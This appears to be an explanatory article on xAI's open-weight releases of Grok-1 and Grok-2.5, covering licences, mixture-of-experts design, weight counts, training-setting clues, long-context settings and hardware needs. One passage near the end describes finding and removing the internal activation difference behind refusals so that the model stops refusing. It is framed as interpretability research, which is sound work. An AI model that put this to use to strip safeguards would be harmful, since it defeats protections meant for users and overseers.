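# The open release of former flagship models such as Grok-1 and Grok-2.5

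## What does it mean to release a former flagship, and which Grok models have been released?

Grok is a chatbot and the family of large language models behind it. Elon Musk started its developer, xAI, in 2023, and the company became part of SpaceX, under a new name, in February 2026. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that sell these models usually keep them on their own servers, where customers send text and get text back. xAI does the same, with two exceptions so far. It released the core files of Grok-1 for anyone to download in March 2024, and those of a model that Musk calls Grok 2.5 in August 2025.

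### What a developer publishes when it publishes weights

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the fixed sequence of calculations that engineers write, and weights, or parameters, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training sets the values of the weights, and Grok-1 has 314 billion of them. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, record every intermediate result, and change any weight to see how the output changes.

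Training usually has two stages. During pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at each position, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which mostly continues text. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also write more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. According to xAI's *Model card*, the company pre-trained Grok-1 on next-token prediction and then fine-tuned it on feedback from people and from early versions of Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters.

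The two Grok releases contain weights from different stages of training. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the weights as the raw base model from a pretraining phase that ended in October 2023. People who downloaded Grok-1 therefore got an earlier version of the model that was answering subscribers on X, Musk's social network, from before its feedback training. The 2025 files hold a post-trained model. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, suggests asking the model its name as a first test, to check that it answers "Grok".

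Neither download contains the whole product. xAI says in the Grok-1 model card that the model cannot search the web on its own, and that search tools and databases make the deployed chatbot more accurate. Anyone who downloads the model and wants these has to supply them.

Musk and much of the press loosely call both releases "open source". Anyone may use, study, change and share open-source software for any purpose, and it comes with the source code needed to rebuild it. People still argue over what the equivalent would be for a language model, but under a strict reading, the developer would have to release the training data and training code as well as the weights. "Open weights" is a more modest term, meaning that the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for download and usually withholds the rest.

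Grok-1 comes closer to the strict reading than its successor. xAI published it under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. The programmer Simon Willison noted that day, in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024), that the licence covers both weights and code, but that xAI disclosed very little about the training data. The code also doesn't let anyone repeat the training. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describe it in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* as a bare-bones program for running the finished model. xAI wrote its own licence for the 2025 release, and it forbids using the model to develop other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Because of that restriction, the 2025 release does not meet the software definition, regardless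 of what the announcement called it, but both releases can accurately be described as open weights.

A flagship is the most capable model that a developer offers as its main product at a given time. When xAI launched the chatbot, in xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), it called Grok-1 its "frontier" model and the engine of the service. Once a newer model takes over, the old one becomes a former flagship, and the developer can publish it without giving away its current best product. Some developers take another route and build a small sibling, a smaller model intended for open release from the start while the flagship stays closed; OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma are the usual examples. A former flagship has a history in the market that a small sibling lacks, since paying customers relied on it as the best thing the company sold. (xAI also uses the word "sibling", for Grok-2 mini, a faster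 and weaker version of Grok-2. But xAI offered that model on X and to business customers alongside Grok-2 itself, so it belongs with the closed products.)

### Mixture of experts

Grok-1 has 314 billion weights but uses only some of them at any moment, because it is a mixture of experts. Asif and colleagues describe this design as increasingly popular and as the rumoured basis of GPT-4 and Gemini, then the largest models from OpenAI and Google.

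A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Inside the model the token takes the form of a list of numbers, x, and each layer transforms that list. In an ordinary layer one large block of weights does most of this work, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts layer holds several such blocks side by side, the experts, together with a small component called a router. The router computes a score for each expert from x and keeps only the few with the highest scores. It converts those scores into proportions, which normally add up to one. The layer then runs x through the selected experts alone and adds up their outputs in those proportions:

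y = Σ gₙ(x) Eₙ(x)

The sum runs over the selected experts. Eₙ(x) is the output of expert n, gₙ(x) is the proportion the router assigns to that expert, and y is the layer's output.

Grok-1 has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024). Suppose the router picks the third and the sixth, with proportions 0.7 and 0.3. Then the output is y = 0.7 E₃(x) + 0.3 E₆(x), and the other six experts do nothing for this token in this layer. The next token may well go to a different pair. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts a subject. The router and the experts are trained together, and any division of labour among the experts comes from that training.

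This gives a mixture-of-experts model two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights in the file, and they determine how much memory the model takes up. Its active parameters are the weights that process one token, and they determine how much arithmetic each token requires. xAI puts the active share of Grok-1 at 25%, or about 79 billion. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the layers also contain parts outside the experts that every token passes through. Running Grok-1 therefore requires memory for all 314 billion weights, even though the computing per token is closer to that of an ordinary model of 80 or 90 billion. Meta's Llama 2 70B, one of the models xAI chose for comparison in 2023, uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token, so it is much closer to Grok-1 in work per token than the total parameter counts suggest.

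### The two releases and their delays

The table lists xAI's main models up to the second release, with the time between launch and publication of the weights.

| Model | Launch | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | 135 days |
| Grok-1.5 | late March 2024 | no | |
| Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | 23 August 2025, as "Grok 2.5" | 375 days |
| Grok 3 | 19 February 2025 | no | |
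| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | no | |

When xAI released Grok-1's weights, the model was still the foundation of the chatbot xAI was selling, so it was not yet a former flagship. xAI announced its replacement within two weeks in *Grok-1.5* and said that early testers and existing users would get the new model "in the coming days". X Premium subscribers in general did not get it until the middle of May.

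xAI described the published weights as a glimpse of its progress up to November 2023, and said it had improved the model's reasoning since. In its own tests, Grok-1.5 solved 50.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, while Grok-1 had solved 23.9%. Gains of that size rarely come from two weeks' work, so xAI probably had Grok-1.5 well advanced when it released Grok-1, and knew the older model was about to become obsolete. This is an inference from the timing, and xAI has not described its reasoning in those posts.

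The 2025 release is a much clearer case. xAI launched Grok-2 in August 2024, on the 13th according to the launch post reprinted by Notebookcheck (2024) and on the 14th according to other accounts. Tweakers reported that when Grok 3 came out the following February, xAI said it would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was running stably, which it expected to take a few months (*xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*). Musk announced the release on X on 23 August 2025 (Dey, 2025, *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, Reuters). By then Grok 3 had been out for 185 days, counting from the date on xAI's own post, and Grok 4 for 45.

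So the published model was two generations old, and both newer generations were substantial advances. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) puts the computing power behind Grok 3 at ten times that of earlier leading models. By xAI's own figures, Grok-2 correctly answered 56.0% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Grok 3 answered 75.4% with its extended reasoning switched off. For Grok 4, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model for correct results, on a scale comparable to pretraining.

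The 375-day delay is uncertain because the model's name is ambiguous. Musk wrote that Grok 2.5 "was our best model last year", in a post quoted in The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). xAI calls the same files Grok 2 on the download page and dates them only by year, as a model it trained and used in 2024. None of the company's launch posts for Grok-1, Grok-1.5, Grok-2, Grok 3 or Grok 4 mentions a Grok 2.5. If the files hold the model launched in August 2024, the delay was a little over a year. If they hold an updated version from late 2024, it could be as short as eight months. Either way, Grok 3 had already replaced the model before anyone could download it.

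Only Grok-2.5 was a former flagship when xAI released it, but Grok-1 became one within weeks of its release. The label fits Grok-1 less exactly because xAI released the base model, which never served as the product. Musk also promised to release Grok 3 about six months after Grok-2.5, but xAI has not published it.

### Why researchers want the weights of an old model

Researchers can study a closed flagship by querying it. They can count how often it refuses requests, test it on exams, or ask the same political question in a hundred phrasings. They cannot see the intermediate results that lead to an answer, retrain the model, or remove a part of it to find out what that part does. The model may also change between experiments. When xAI launched Grok 3, it said that training was still going on and that it planned frequent updates over the following months, so a result from March might not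 hold in May. A downloaded model does not change, so another group can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

Developers' documentation only partly makes up for this. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gave xAI zero on whether it names the main sources of data from its own products and services that it uses to build its model. Outsiders cannot tell from what xAI has published how much people's conversations with Grok shape the next Grok.

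Researchers therefore look for a proxy, a model they can study in place of one they cannot open, in the hope that the findings carry over. Any opened model from the same developer is a candidate, because a company tends to reuse software, data and methods from one model to the next. There is some direct evidence of this at xAI, which described the training software for Grok-1 as its own system built on JAX (a numerical library) and Rust (a programming language), and named both again for Grok-1.5. But shared tools do not guarantee similar behaviour, and a change like the much heavier reinforcement learning in Grok 4 could make an older model a poor guide to the newer one.

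The usefulness of released Grok weights to researchers also depends on the stage of training they come from. Researchers might learn something from the Grok-1 weights about how xAI pre-trained its models in 2023. But those weights are of little use for studying the assistant's behavior, such as why Grok refuses some requests and answers others, because xAI did the post-training afterwards. For those questions, Grok-2.5 is the only xAI model whose weights outsiders can examine.

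## What can be learned from the Grok-1 files themselves?

The Grok-1 release consists of a small program and the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. xAI wrote the program in JAX and put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It offered the weights as a torrent, a download that users pass on to one another. Willison gives the torrent's size as 318.24 GB. xAI notes that the Apache 2.0 licence covers only this code and these weights, not any other Grok model.

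xAI also hosts the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Besides the weights, the repository there, xAI's *grok-1*, contains a README file of 975 bytes and a RELEASE file of 1.15 kB. xAI published no technical paper about the model, and it also kept back the training data, the training code and the chat model. A Chinese blogger who copied out xAI's model code in full, in *【马斯克开源GROK-1模型】意味着什么?* (roughly, "What does Musk's open-sourcing of Grok-1 mean?"), remarked that xAI had praised its efficient training infrastructure without publishing it.

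The weights are a rounded copy of the ones xAI trained, and xAI has not released the unrounded original. Lockwood notes in *Grok-1* that xAI quantized the weights to 8 bits, so each takes up one byte instead of the two or four that training software normally uses. xAI stored most of them as small whole numbers, which the program multiplies by scale factors shared among many weights to recover approximate values. An early README text in Hugging Face's *Update README.md* calls the download the "int8" checkpoint (a saved copy of a model).

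The program runs the model wastefully. It makes two copies of each token, one for each selected expert, sends each copy through all eight experts, and keeps only the result from that copy's expert, so it does sixteen expert calculations per token when only two are needed. xAI warns about this in the README and explains that it wanted to check that the model was correct without writing specialised low-level routines. The speed of the example code is therefore no guide to how fast Grok ran on xAI's servers.

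### Counting the weights

Anyone can check the totals that xAI gives, 314 billion weights with 25% active, against the model's dimensions.

Grok-1 represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers (the model's width) and passes the list through 64 layers, each with eight experts. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, write the calculation inside an expert as

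E(x) = W_down (W_up x ⊙ act(W_gate x))

Here x is the token's list of 6,144 numbers, which the matrices W_up and W_gate each expand to 32,768. The function act pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. ⊙ means multiplying the two expanded lists entry by entry, so the gate controls how much of each entry gets through. W_down then shrinks the result back to 6,144 numbers.

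The README omits the figure of 32,768, but the model code calculates it as the width (6,144) times 8 times two thirds, and Lo and colleagues list the same number. Each expert therefore has 3 × 6,144 × 32,768 weights, or about 604 million. With eight experts in each of 64 layers, the experts have about 309 billion weights in total.

Most of the other weights belong to attention, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has three matrices that turn a token's list into queries, keys and values. The model compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. A fourth matrix combines the results. In Grok-1 the query and output matrices have 6,144 × 6,144 weights each, and the key and value matrices have 6,144 × 1,024 each, for a total of 88 million per layer.

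| Part of the model | Weights in total | Weights used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 309,237,645,312 | 77,309,411,328 |
| Attention | 5,637,144,576 | 5,637,144,576 |
| Token table (131,072 × 6,144) | 805,306,368 | 805,306,368 |
| Routers | 3,145,728 | 3,145,728 |
| Normalisation factors | 1,579,008 | 1,579,008 |
| Total | 315,684,820,992 | 83,756,587,008 |

The total is 1.7 billion, or about 0.5%, above xAI's figure. Without the token table the count is 314.9 billion, so xAI may have left the table out and rounded down.

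The size of the download supports the higher count. At one byte per weight, the experts and the attention matrices take up 314.9 GB. The code declares the token table as 32-bit numbers and has no way to read it in 8-bit form, so the table should add 3.2 GB, for a total of 318.1 GB. Willison reported 318.24 GB, and the scale factors could easily account for the difference.

The number of files also matches the model's architecture. *Grok-1 Weights Released*, by CAAI, an applied AI centre at the University of Kentucky, reports that the centre's download contained 770 files totalling 296 GB. That size matches the torrent if the centre counted in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones. Each layer needs twelve arrays of numbers: four for attention, three for the experts (each array covers all eight), one for the router and four for normalisation. The 64 layers therefore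 need 768 arrays, and the token table and a final normalisation bring the count to 770, so the checkpoint apparently contains only the finished model.

The active share comes out at 83.8 billion weights, or 26.5%. xAI's 25% is simply two experts out of eight.

### The other settings

Grok-1 has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and stores a list of 6,144 numbers for each one in a single table. The model looks up its input tokens in this table. To predict the next token, it compares its final list with every row of the same table, and the closest match becomes the most likely token. This design, called tied embeddings, avoids the need for a second table of 805 million weights.

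The model handles up to 8,192 tokens at once. It tracks word order with rotary embeddings, which rotate each token's queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. This method adds no weights, so the 8,192-token limit does not affect the size of any file, and outsiders have to rely on xAI for the figure.

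Grok-1 computes attention in parallel units called heads. It has 48 heads for queries but only 8 for keys and values, so six query heads share each set of keys and values. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, mainly saves memory while the model generates text, because the program must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For a full context of 8,192 tokens, they take up about 2.1 GB in xAI's code, compared with 12.9 GB if each query head had its own set.

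The code also normalises more often than a standard design. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which stops values from growing or shrinking out of control across layers. A common design normalises before attention and before the expert block. Grok-1 also normalises after each of them, making four normalisations per layer.

The router in Grok-1 calculates proportions across all eight experts and keeps the two largest without rescaling them, so the two add up to less than one. One of the extra normalisations then cancels this out by resetting the size of the combined output. Only the ratio between the two proportions matters, so 0.5 and 0.2 have the same effect as 0.71 and 0.29, which add up to one.

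xAI also put a ceiling on the attention scores, the numbers that measure how well a query matches a key. The code replaces each score s with 30 × tanh(s/30), a function that barely changes small scores and never goes beyond 30 in either direction. A score of 10 becomes 9.6, and a score of 100 becomes 29.9. xAI doesn't give a reason, though a limit like this would prevent a single extreme score from destabilising training.

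### What the multipliers suggest about training

Three of the settings look arbitrary. The programmer teleprint-me, in *Convert grok-1 weight to torch*, copied them from xAI's run script:

- The code multiplies each token's list by 78.38 at the start.
- It multiplies the attention scores by 0.0884.
- It multiplies the final scores for the next token by 0.577.

vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has the same three values built in as defaults. They are √6,144, 1/√128 and 1/√3.

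Several researchers have taken these numbers as a sign of how xAI chose its training settings. The most important of these is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally find a good learning rate by trial and error, but many trials of a model with over 300 billion weights would be too expensive. They would prefer to tune a small model and reuse the result, but the best learning rate usually changes as a model gets wider.

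The maximal update parametrization, or µP, is meant to solve this. It specifies how the initial size of the weights and the learning rate of each part of the model should change with width, so that a setting that is best for a small model stays best for a large one. Lingle (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploration of µ-Transfer*, tested µP on models 128, 512 and 2,048 numbers wide, the largest with 1.2 billion weights. Of the five base learning rates he tried, the same one gave the best result at every width. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that developers who tuned large models by hand, at great expense, ended up with learning rates that fall with width in roughly the way µP prescribes.

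Lingle lists xAI among a few developers that have adopted µP. *u-µP* (2024), which proposes a variant of the method, says only that the multipliers in the Grok code suggest xAI used µP. Neither explains the reasoning, but it can be reconstructed from the numbers.

The attention multiplier is no evidence either way, because dividing the scores by the square root of the head width, here 128, has been standard since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The embedding multiplier of √6,144 is weak evidence, because the original transformer also multiplied its embeddings by the square root of the width. The output multiplier is more informative, because its value of 1/√3 equals √(2,048/6,144), as one would expect if xAI had scaled its settings up from a reference model 2,048 numbers wide.

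On its own, that could be a coincidence, but the formulas that fit Grok-1 also fit xAI's next released model. This successor is 8,192 numbers wide, and a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face lists an embedding multiplier of 90.51, which is √8,192 rounded, and an output multiplier of 0.5, which is √(2,048/8,192).

The formulas also match what µP requires. Under µP, the input weights, which are used to read tokens in, should start at the same typical size whatever the width. The output weights, which are used to predict the next token, should start at a size inversely proportional to the width, so the ratio of input to output size should grow in proportion to the width. Because Grok-1 uses one table for both jobs, that ratio depends only on the two multipliers. It is 135.8 in Grok-1 and 181.0 in the next model, an increase by a factor of 1.33, which matches the increase in width from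 6,144 to 8,192. Under the conventional scheme that Lingle uses for comparison, where the output weights shrink only with the square root of the width, the ratio would have grown by a factor of 1.15.

There is also circumstantial evidence. Greg Yang, the lead researcher behind µP, was one of xAI's founders in 2023.

xAI therefore probably used µP or something close to it. Its announcement and README do not mention the method, though, and the files contain only part of the evidence that would confirm it. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), on a family of models from the chipmaker Cerebras, lists four changes that µP makes to an ordinary model. It multiplies the embeddings and the output scores, shrinks the initial weights, and lowers the learning rates. The first two are part of the finished model, so any program that runs it must include them. The other two apply only during training, and xAI's code does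 not include them. The code sets every weight to zero before loading the checkpoint, so it does not show how large the weights were at the start of training.

xAI also didn't follow the textbook µP recipe throughout, and Grok-1 has features that caused trouble in Lingle's experiments. When he used the standard attention multiplier with heads of width 128, as in Grok-1, the best learning rate for his smallest model was a quarter of that for the two larger ones. When he added learned normalisation factors, which Grok-1 also has, the best rate for the largest model was a sixteenth of that for the smaller ones. He ran each experiment only once, and his models were tiny next to Grok-1, so these results do not show that the method would have failed for xAI. But a developer who combined µP with these features would have had reason to adjust the rules.

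Outsiders also cannot tell whether xAI used a special learning-rate rule for grouped-query attention. Researchers were still deriving µP rules for it more than two years after xAI trained Grok-1 (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GQA-µP*). But xAI may not have needed a special rule, because Lingle found that the best learning rate carried over from smaller to larger models even in an extreme version, where all the query heads share one set of keys and values. Outsiders can reasonably infer that xAI planned its settings around a smaller reference model, but they cannot tell how it set the learning rate for each part of the model or how well the plan worked.

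### What the files leave out

The largest gap is the mixture of training data. xAI says only that it used "a large amount of text data". The vocabulary gives some hints because developers build it from common word fragments in sample text, so a researcher could look for fragments from particular languages or kinds of document. If the model recites a known text when prompted, that text was probably in the data. Neither method would show what share of the data came from books, code, web pages or posts on X.

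The files also don't show how long xAI trained the model. A developer who pauses training usually saves a count of completed steps and, for each weight, running averages that the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) needs to continue. All 770 files contain only the model itself, so neither is included. The learning rate and the schedule on which xAI raised or lowered it are missing too.

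Without knowing how much text Grok-1 was trained on, it is hard to judge whether xAI used its 314 billion weights well. In the discussion *xAI releases Grok base model*, one commenter said the model was much larger than they expected for its performance. Another replied that a large model was probably smarter for the computing power spent on it, and made sense as practice for scaling further if xAI did not mean it to last. The files are not enough to settle this, because a large model trained on little text can perform about as well as a smaller one trained on much more.

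The released files also lack the chat model's behaviour. When CAAI ran the code's example prompt, a sentence about the answer to life, the universe and everything being 42, the model continued with a reflection on getting a job in the games industry. CAAI then asked for a conversation between a therapist and a client, with detailed instructions on tone and pace. Claude 3, Mistral Medium and ChatGPT 3.5, which are all post-trained, wrote the conversation. Grok-1 instead added an instruction that the conversation should end with the client saying goodbye, and repeated it until the output ended.

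## What can be learned from the Grok-2.5 files themselves?

xAI ran more than one version of Grok-2 in 2024, and neither the 2025 files nor their download page gives a version number.

### Which version is it?

Musk at first called the model Grok 2, which is also its name on the download page. In early August 2025, shortly after OpenAI published two open-weight models, he wrote that it was "high time we open sourced Grok 2", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says xAI Will Open Source Grok 2 Chatbot*. By the time of the release on 23 August he was calling it Grok 2.5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Neither he nor xAI explained the change of name.

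One explanation is that xAI updated the model. In December 2024 it began giving all users of X a new version of Grok-2, which it described as three times faster, more accurate, and better at following instructions and handling different languages. Business customers, who use the model through xAI's programming interface (API), got versions named grok-2-1212 and grok-2-vision-1212, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The digits look like a date, 12 December.

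The December version seems more likely. A number above 2 would fit an improved Grok-2, and the improved version would also have been xAI's best model of 2024, which is how Musk described the one he released. The context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once) also fits. LLM Gateway's *Grok-2 (1212)*, a listing by a company that resells access to models, gives about 131,100 tokens for the December version, and the released configuration file sets a maximum of 131,072. That match is weak evidence, though, because the August version may have had the same limit. The files could also hold an internal version that no customer used, since xAI's description of the model as one "used at xAI" would fit that too.

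LLM Gateway lists grok-2-1212 as deprecated from 8 August 2025 and switched off from 15 September, so for 23 days outsiders could have given the same prompts to the API version and the downloaded one. Now they can only compare the download with API answers saved before the shutdown.

The test scores that xAI published for Grok-2 may come from a different version than the one in the files, so a researcher who needs a score for the released model has to run the test again.

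### What the download contains

According to xAI, the download has 42 files and takes up about 500 GB. The model's Hugging Face page explains how to download the files, start the model in SGLang (an open-source program for running language models) and send it a question. The page ends with a line about the licence, and has no test scores or safety documentation. Hugging Face shows a warning on it because xAI did not fill in the standard description fields.

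The European Open Source AI Index has found no further documentation since. The index, supported by the Dutch Research Council, records what developers disclose about their models. Its April 2026 edition lists the post-trained weights as available and the base model as unknown. It found no information about the training data, no training code and no paper.

The files contain only a text model. The configuration file has no settings for an image component, so the release does not include whatever allowed grok-2-vision-1212 to read images.

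### Counting the weights

As with Grok-1, readers can check the published size against the configuration file. It gives a width of 8,192 and 64 layers, each with eight experts, of which the router picks two for each token. It also lists two easily confused inner widths. The vLLM code shows that the experts use the smaller one, 16,384, while the larger one, 32,768, belongs to an additional block in each layer that every token passes through.

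Each expert has three matrices, as in Grok-1, so it has 3 × 8,192 × 16,384 weights, or about 403 million. The always-active block has 3 × 8,192 × 32,768 weights, or about 805 million. Attention uses 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, each 128 numbers wide, for a total of 151 million weights per layer.

| Part of the model | Weights in total | Weights used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 206,158,430,208 | 51,539,607,552 |
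| Always-active blocks | 51,539,607,552 | 51,539,607,552 |
| Attention | 9,663,676,416 | 9,663,676,416 |
| Two token tables (131,072 × 8,192 each) | 2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Routers | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 |
| Normalisation factors | 2,105,344 | 2,105,344 |
| Total | 269,515,497,472 | 114,896,674,816 |

Dell's copy of the download page, which it keeps for owners of its servers, lists 269.5 billion parameters. The total in the table matches this figure because it counts two token tables, one for reading tokens in and one for predicting the next token. With a single shared token table, as in Grok-1, the total would be 268.4 billion.

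The file size is a second check. The configuration file sets the number format to bfloat16, which takes two bytes per weight, so the weights should take up 539.0 GB. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, gives the same figure. This equals 502 binary gigabytes, which explains xAI's figure of "approximately 500 GB".

Grok-2.5 uses 114.9 billion weights for each token, or 42.6% of its total. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025) also lists 270 billion weights in total and 115 billion active. A 42.6% share is unusually high for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, about 5.5%.

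### The always-active block

The extra block accounts for much of the high active share. Each layer of Grok-2.5 combines the outputs of its selected experts as Grok-1 does, but it also sends the token through the block and adds the result:

y = (Σ gₙ(x) Eₙ(x) + B(x)) / √2

B(x) is the output of the always-active block, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The sum of two unrelated outputs of similar size is about √2 times as large as either, and dividing by √2 corrects for this. In the finished model this division makes almost no difference, because the next step normalises the size of the result.

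The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2025) describes the block as in effect a shared expert, one that every token uses whatever the router decides. DeepSeek V3 has one in each mixture-of-experts layer, next to 256 ordinary experts of which the router picks eight. Raschka cites the earlier DeepSpeedMoE paper, which found that models with a shared expert performed better than models without one. He suggests that the shared expert learns common patterns so that several experts don't each have to, which leaves the others more room for specialised patterns.

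He also notes one difference, that the inner width of xAI's block is twice that of its experts. The block therefore has exactly as many weights as the two selected experts together. It does half of the computation in Grok-2.5's expert layers, while the shared expert in DeepSeek V3 does about a ninth because it is one of nine active experts. The setting that turns the block on is called "residual_moe", which suggests the design can also be seen as an ordinary large model with a mixture of experts added alongside.

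xAI has not said why it added the block, and other developers have had mixed results with shared experts. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba used them in an earlier model and dropped them in Qwen3. Junyang Lin, one of its developers, told Raschka that the team had not seen a large enough improvement and worried that a shared expert would make it harder to run the model efficiently. Raschka regards xAI's choice of eight large experts as an older style, since newer designs tend to have many small ones.

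The block also makes the experts harder to study. To learn what an expert does, a researcher might switch it off or record which tokens the router sends to it. In Grok-2.5, half of the work in these layers goes through the same block for every token, so the router's choices are less informative about how the model handles a text than they would be without the block.

xAI's configuration file doesn't specify whether a program should rescale the router's proportions for the two selected experts so that they add up to one. Rescaling makes no difference in Grok-1, but it does in Grok-2.5, because the layer adds the block's output before the normalisation that would cancel the effect. If the proportions are 0.5 and 0.2, then without rescaling the experts count for only 70% as much against the block as they would with it. Debian's *grok.cpp*, a copy of the code that llama.cpp uses for Grok models,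 rescales the proportions, while vLLM makes rescaling optional. Two groups running the same weights in different programs could therefore get slightly different behaviour, and should check this setting before they compare results.

### The settings for long texts

Several settings suggest that xAI built the model for texts of up to 8,192 tokens and then raised the limit 16-fold, to 131,072. The change affects the rotary embeddings, the rotations that encode how far apart two tokens are.

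Each attention head in Grok-2.5 has queries and keys of 128 numbers, which the model rotates as 64 pairs. The first pair turns by one radian per token, or a full turn about every six tokens, which helps tell neighbouring tokens apart. Each later pair turns more slowly than the one before, and the slow pairs encode long distances. A setting called the base determines how much slower each pair is. With the widely used base of 10,000, the slowest pair would complete a turn in about 54,000 tokens, less than half of Grok-2.5's maximum context length. xAI set the base to 208,533,496, so the slowest pair needs nearly a billion tokens.

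A larger base is not enough if the model learned on shorter texts. Over 8,192 tokens a slow pair goes through only part of a turn, so in a longer text it would reach angles that the model had never seen in training. The published method YaRN deals with this by slowing down the slow pairs and leaving the fast ones alone. The configuration file has the settings for a method of this kind, and they imply the following:

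- The 18 fastest pairs, which complete at least eight turns in 8,192 tokens, keep their speed.
- The 40 slowest pairs, which complete less than one turn, rotate 16 times more slowly, so at token 131,072 they reach the angle they would otherwise have reached at token 8,192.
- The six pairs in between get intermediate speeds.

SGLang added support for this on the day of the release, when the developer merrymercy merged a change to its code. An automated reviewer, Google's Gemini Code Assist, summarised the change as adding scaling similar to YaRN and a "temperature" adjustment for attention. Its summary needs some care, since it misread "XAI" in the code as "explainable AI". The reviewer also flagged a likely bug, because the code calculates the factor that YaRN normally uses to strengthen attention in long texts but does not apply it.

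But this may well be deliberate. Attention divides a fixed total among all earlier tokens, so in a long text each token's share can become very small. YaRN's factor counteracts this by enlarging the differences between scores, and xAI's temperature adjustment probably has the same purpose. The configuration file sets a length of 1,024 for it, presumably the point at which it starts to take effect. vLLM's attention code for the Grok models does not read this setting. Anyone studying how Grok-2.5 handles long documents would do well to use SGLang, which xAI recommends, or at least check that another program gives the same answers.

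Two further settings turn off sliding-window attention, which saves computation by limiting some layers to the most recent part of the text. Every layer of Grok-2.5 can therefore use all of the preceding text.

### What a post-trained model makes it possible to study

To get normal answers from Grok-2.5, the user has to put the text in the model's chat template, the format xAI used in post-training. xAI's sample request starts with a label for the human, followed by the question, a separator and a label for the assistant, and the model then writes its reply. Unsloth warns that llama.cpp may give incorrect results unless the user turns on its template option.

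Companies often set a chatbot's name and manner in a system prompt, a set of instructions that they put before every conversation. The sample request, which asks the model its name, has no system prompt, so the name must come from the weights. Researchers can also run the model without instructions to test other parts of its persona, such as its jokes or its willingness to take sides.

Researchers can also measure how the system prompt affects the model's answers. Users of the online chatbot cannot remove xAI's prompt, but a researcher with the weights can ask the same questions with no system prompt, a neutral one, and one that tells the model to be blunt, then count how many answers change. The release does not include the system prompt that xAI used in 2024, so these tests will not reproduce what people on X saw at the time.

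Researchers can measure the model's opinions more exactly with the weights than through a chat window. Suppose a researcher asks the model to answer "agree" or "disagree" to a political statement. The online service returns one answer each time, so estimating how firmly the model leans takes many repetitions. A single run of the downloaded model gives the probability of each word, say 62% for "agree" and 30% for "disagree".

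The files let researchers look for the causes of refusals. They can record the numbers passing between layers while the model reads requests it refuses and similar ones it accepts, and look for a consistent difference. If they remove that difference and the model stops refusing, they have found part of the mechanism. Refusal rates also depend on how randomly the program picks each word. Unsloth notes that xAI published no recommended settings for this, so researchers need to report the ones they used.

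Without the matching base model, researchers will find it much harder to tell where these behaviours came from. If Grok-2.5 leans one way on a political question, the cause could be the text xAI used for pretraining, the people who rated its answers, or examples xAI wrote to encourage that leaning. With both models, researchers could compare the base model's leaning with Grok-2.5's and attribute the change to post-training. They could also subtract one set of weights from the other to see which layers changed most.

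Researchers can partly work around the missing base model by leaving out the chat template and having Grok-2.5 continue ordinary text. The result only approximates the base model, because post-training changed the weights. Grok-1's base model is not a good substitute. It is narrower than Grok-2.5, so the two sets of weights cannot be matched one to one, and any difference in behaviour would reflect the new design and newer data as well as post-training.

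## What does it take to run, modify and lawfully use these models?

Anyone who wants to record a refusal or measure an opinion inside Grok-2.5 first needs a machine that can hold the model. A program that runs a language model normally loads all the weights into the memory of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. The space they need depends on two numbers:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

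| Bits per weight | Grok-1 (315.7 billion weights) | Grok-2.5 (269.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 631 GB | 539 GB |
| 8 | 316 GB | 270 GB |
| 4 | 158 GB | 135 GB |

xAI published Grok-1 at 8 bits and Grok-2.5 at 16, so the smaller model is the larger download. Converting Grok-1 to 16 bits doubles its size without restoring the detail that xAI rounded away. Going down to 4 bits leaves each weight only 16 possible values before scaling, compared with 256 at 8 bits. The model usually gets slightly worse, so a researcher who finds something odd in a 4-bit copy should check that the rounding did not cause it.

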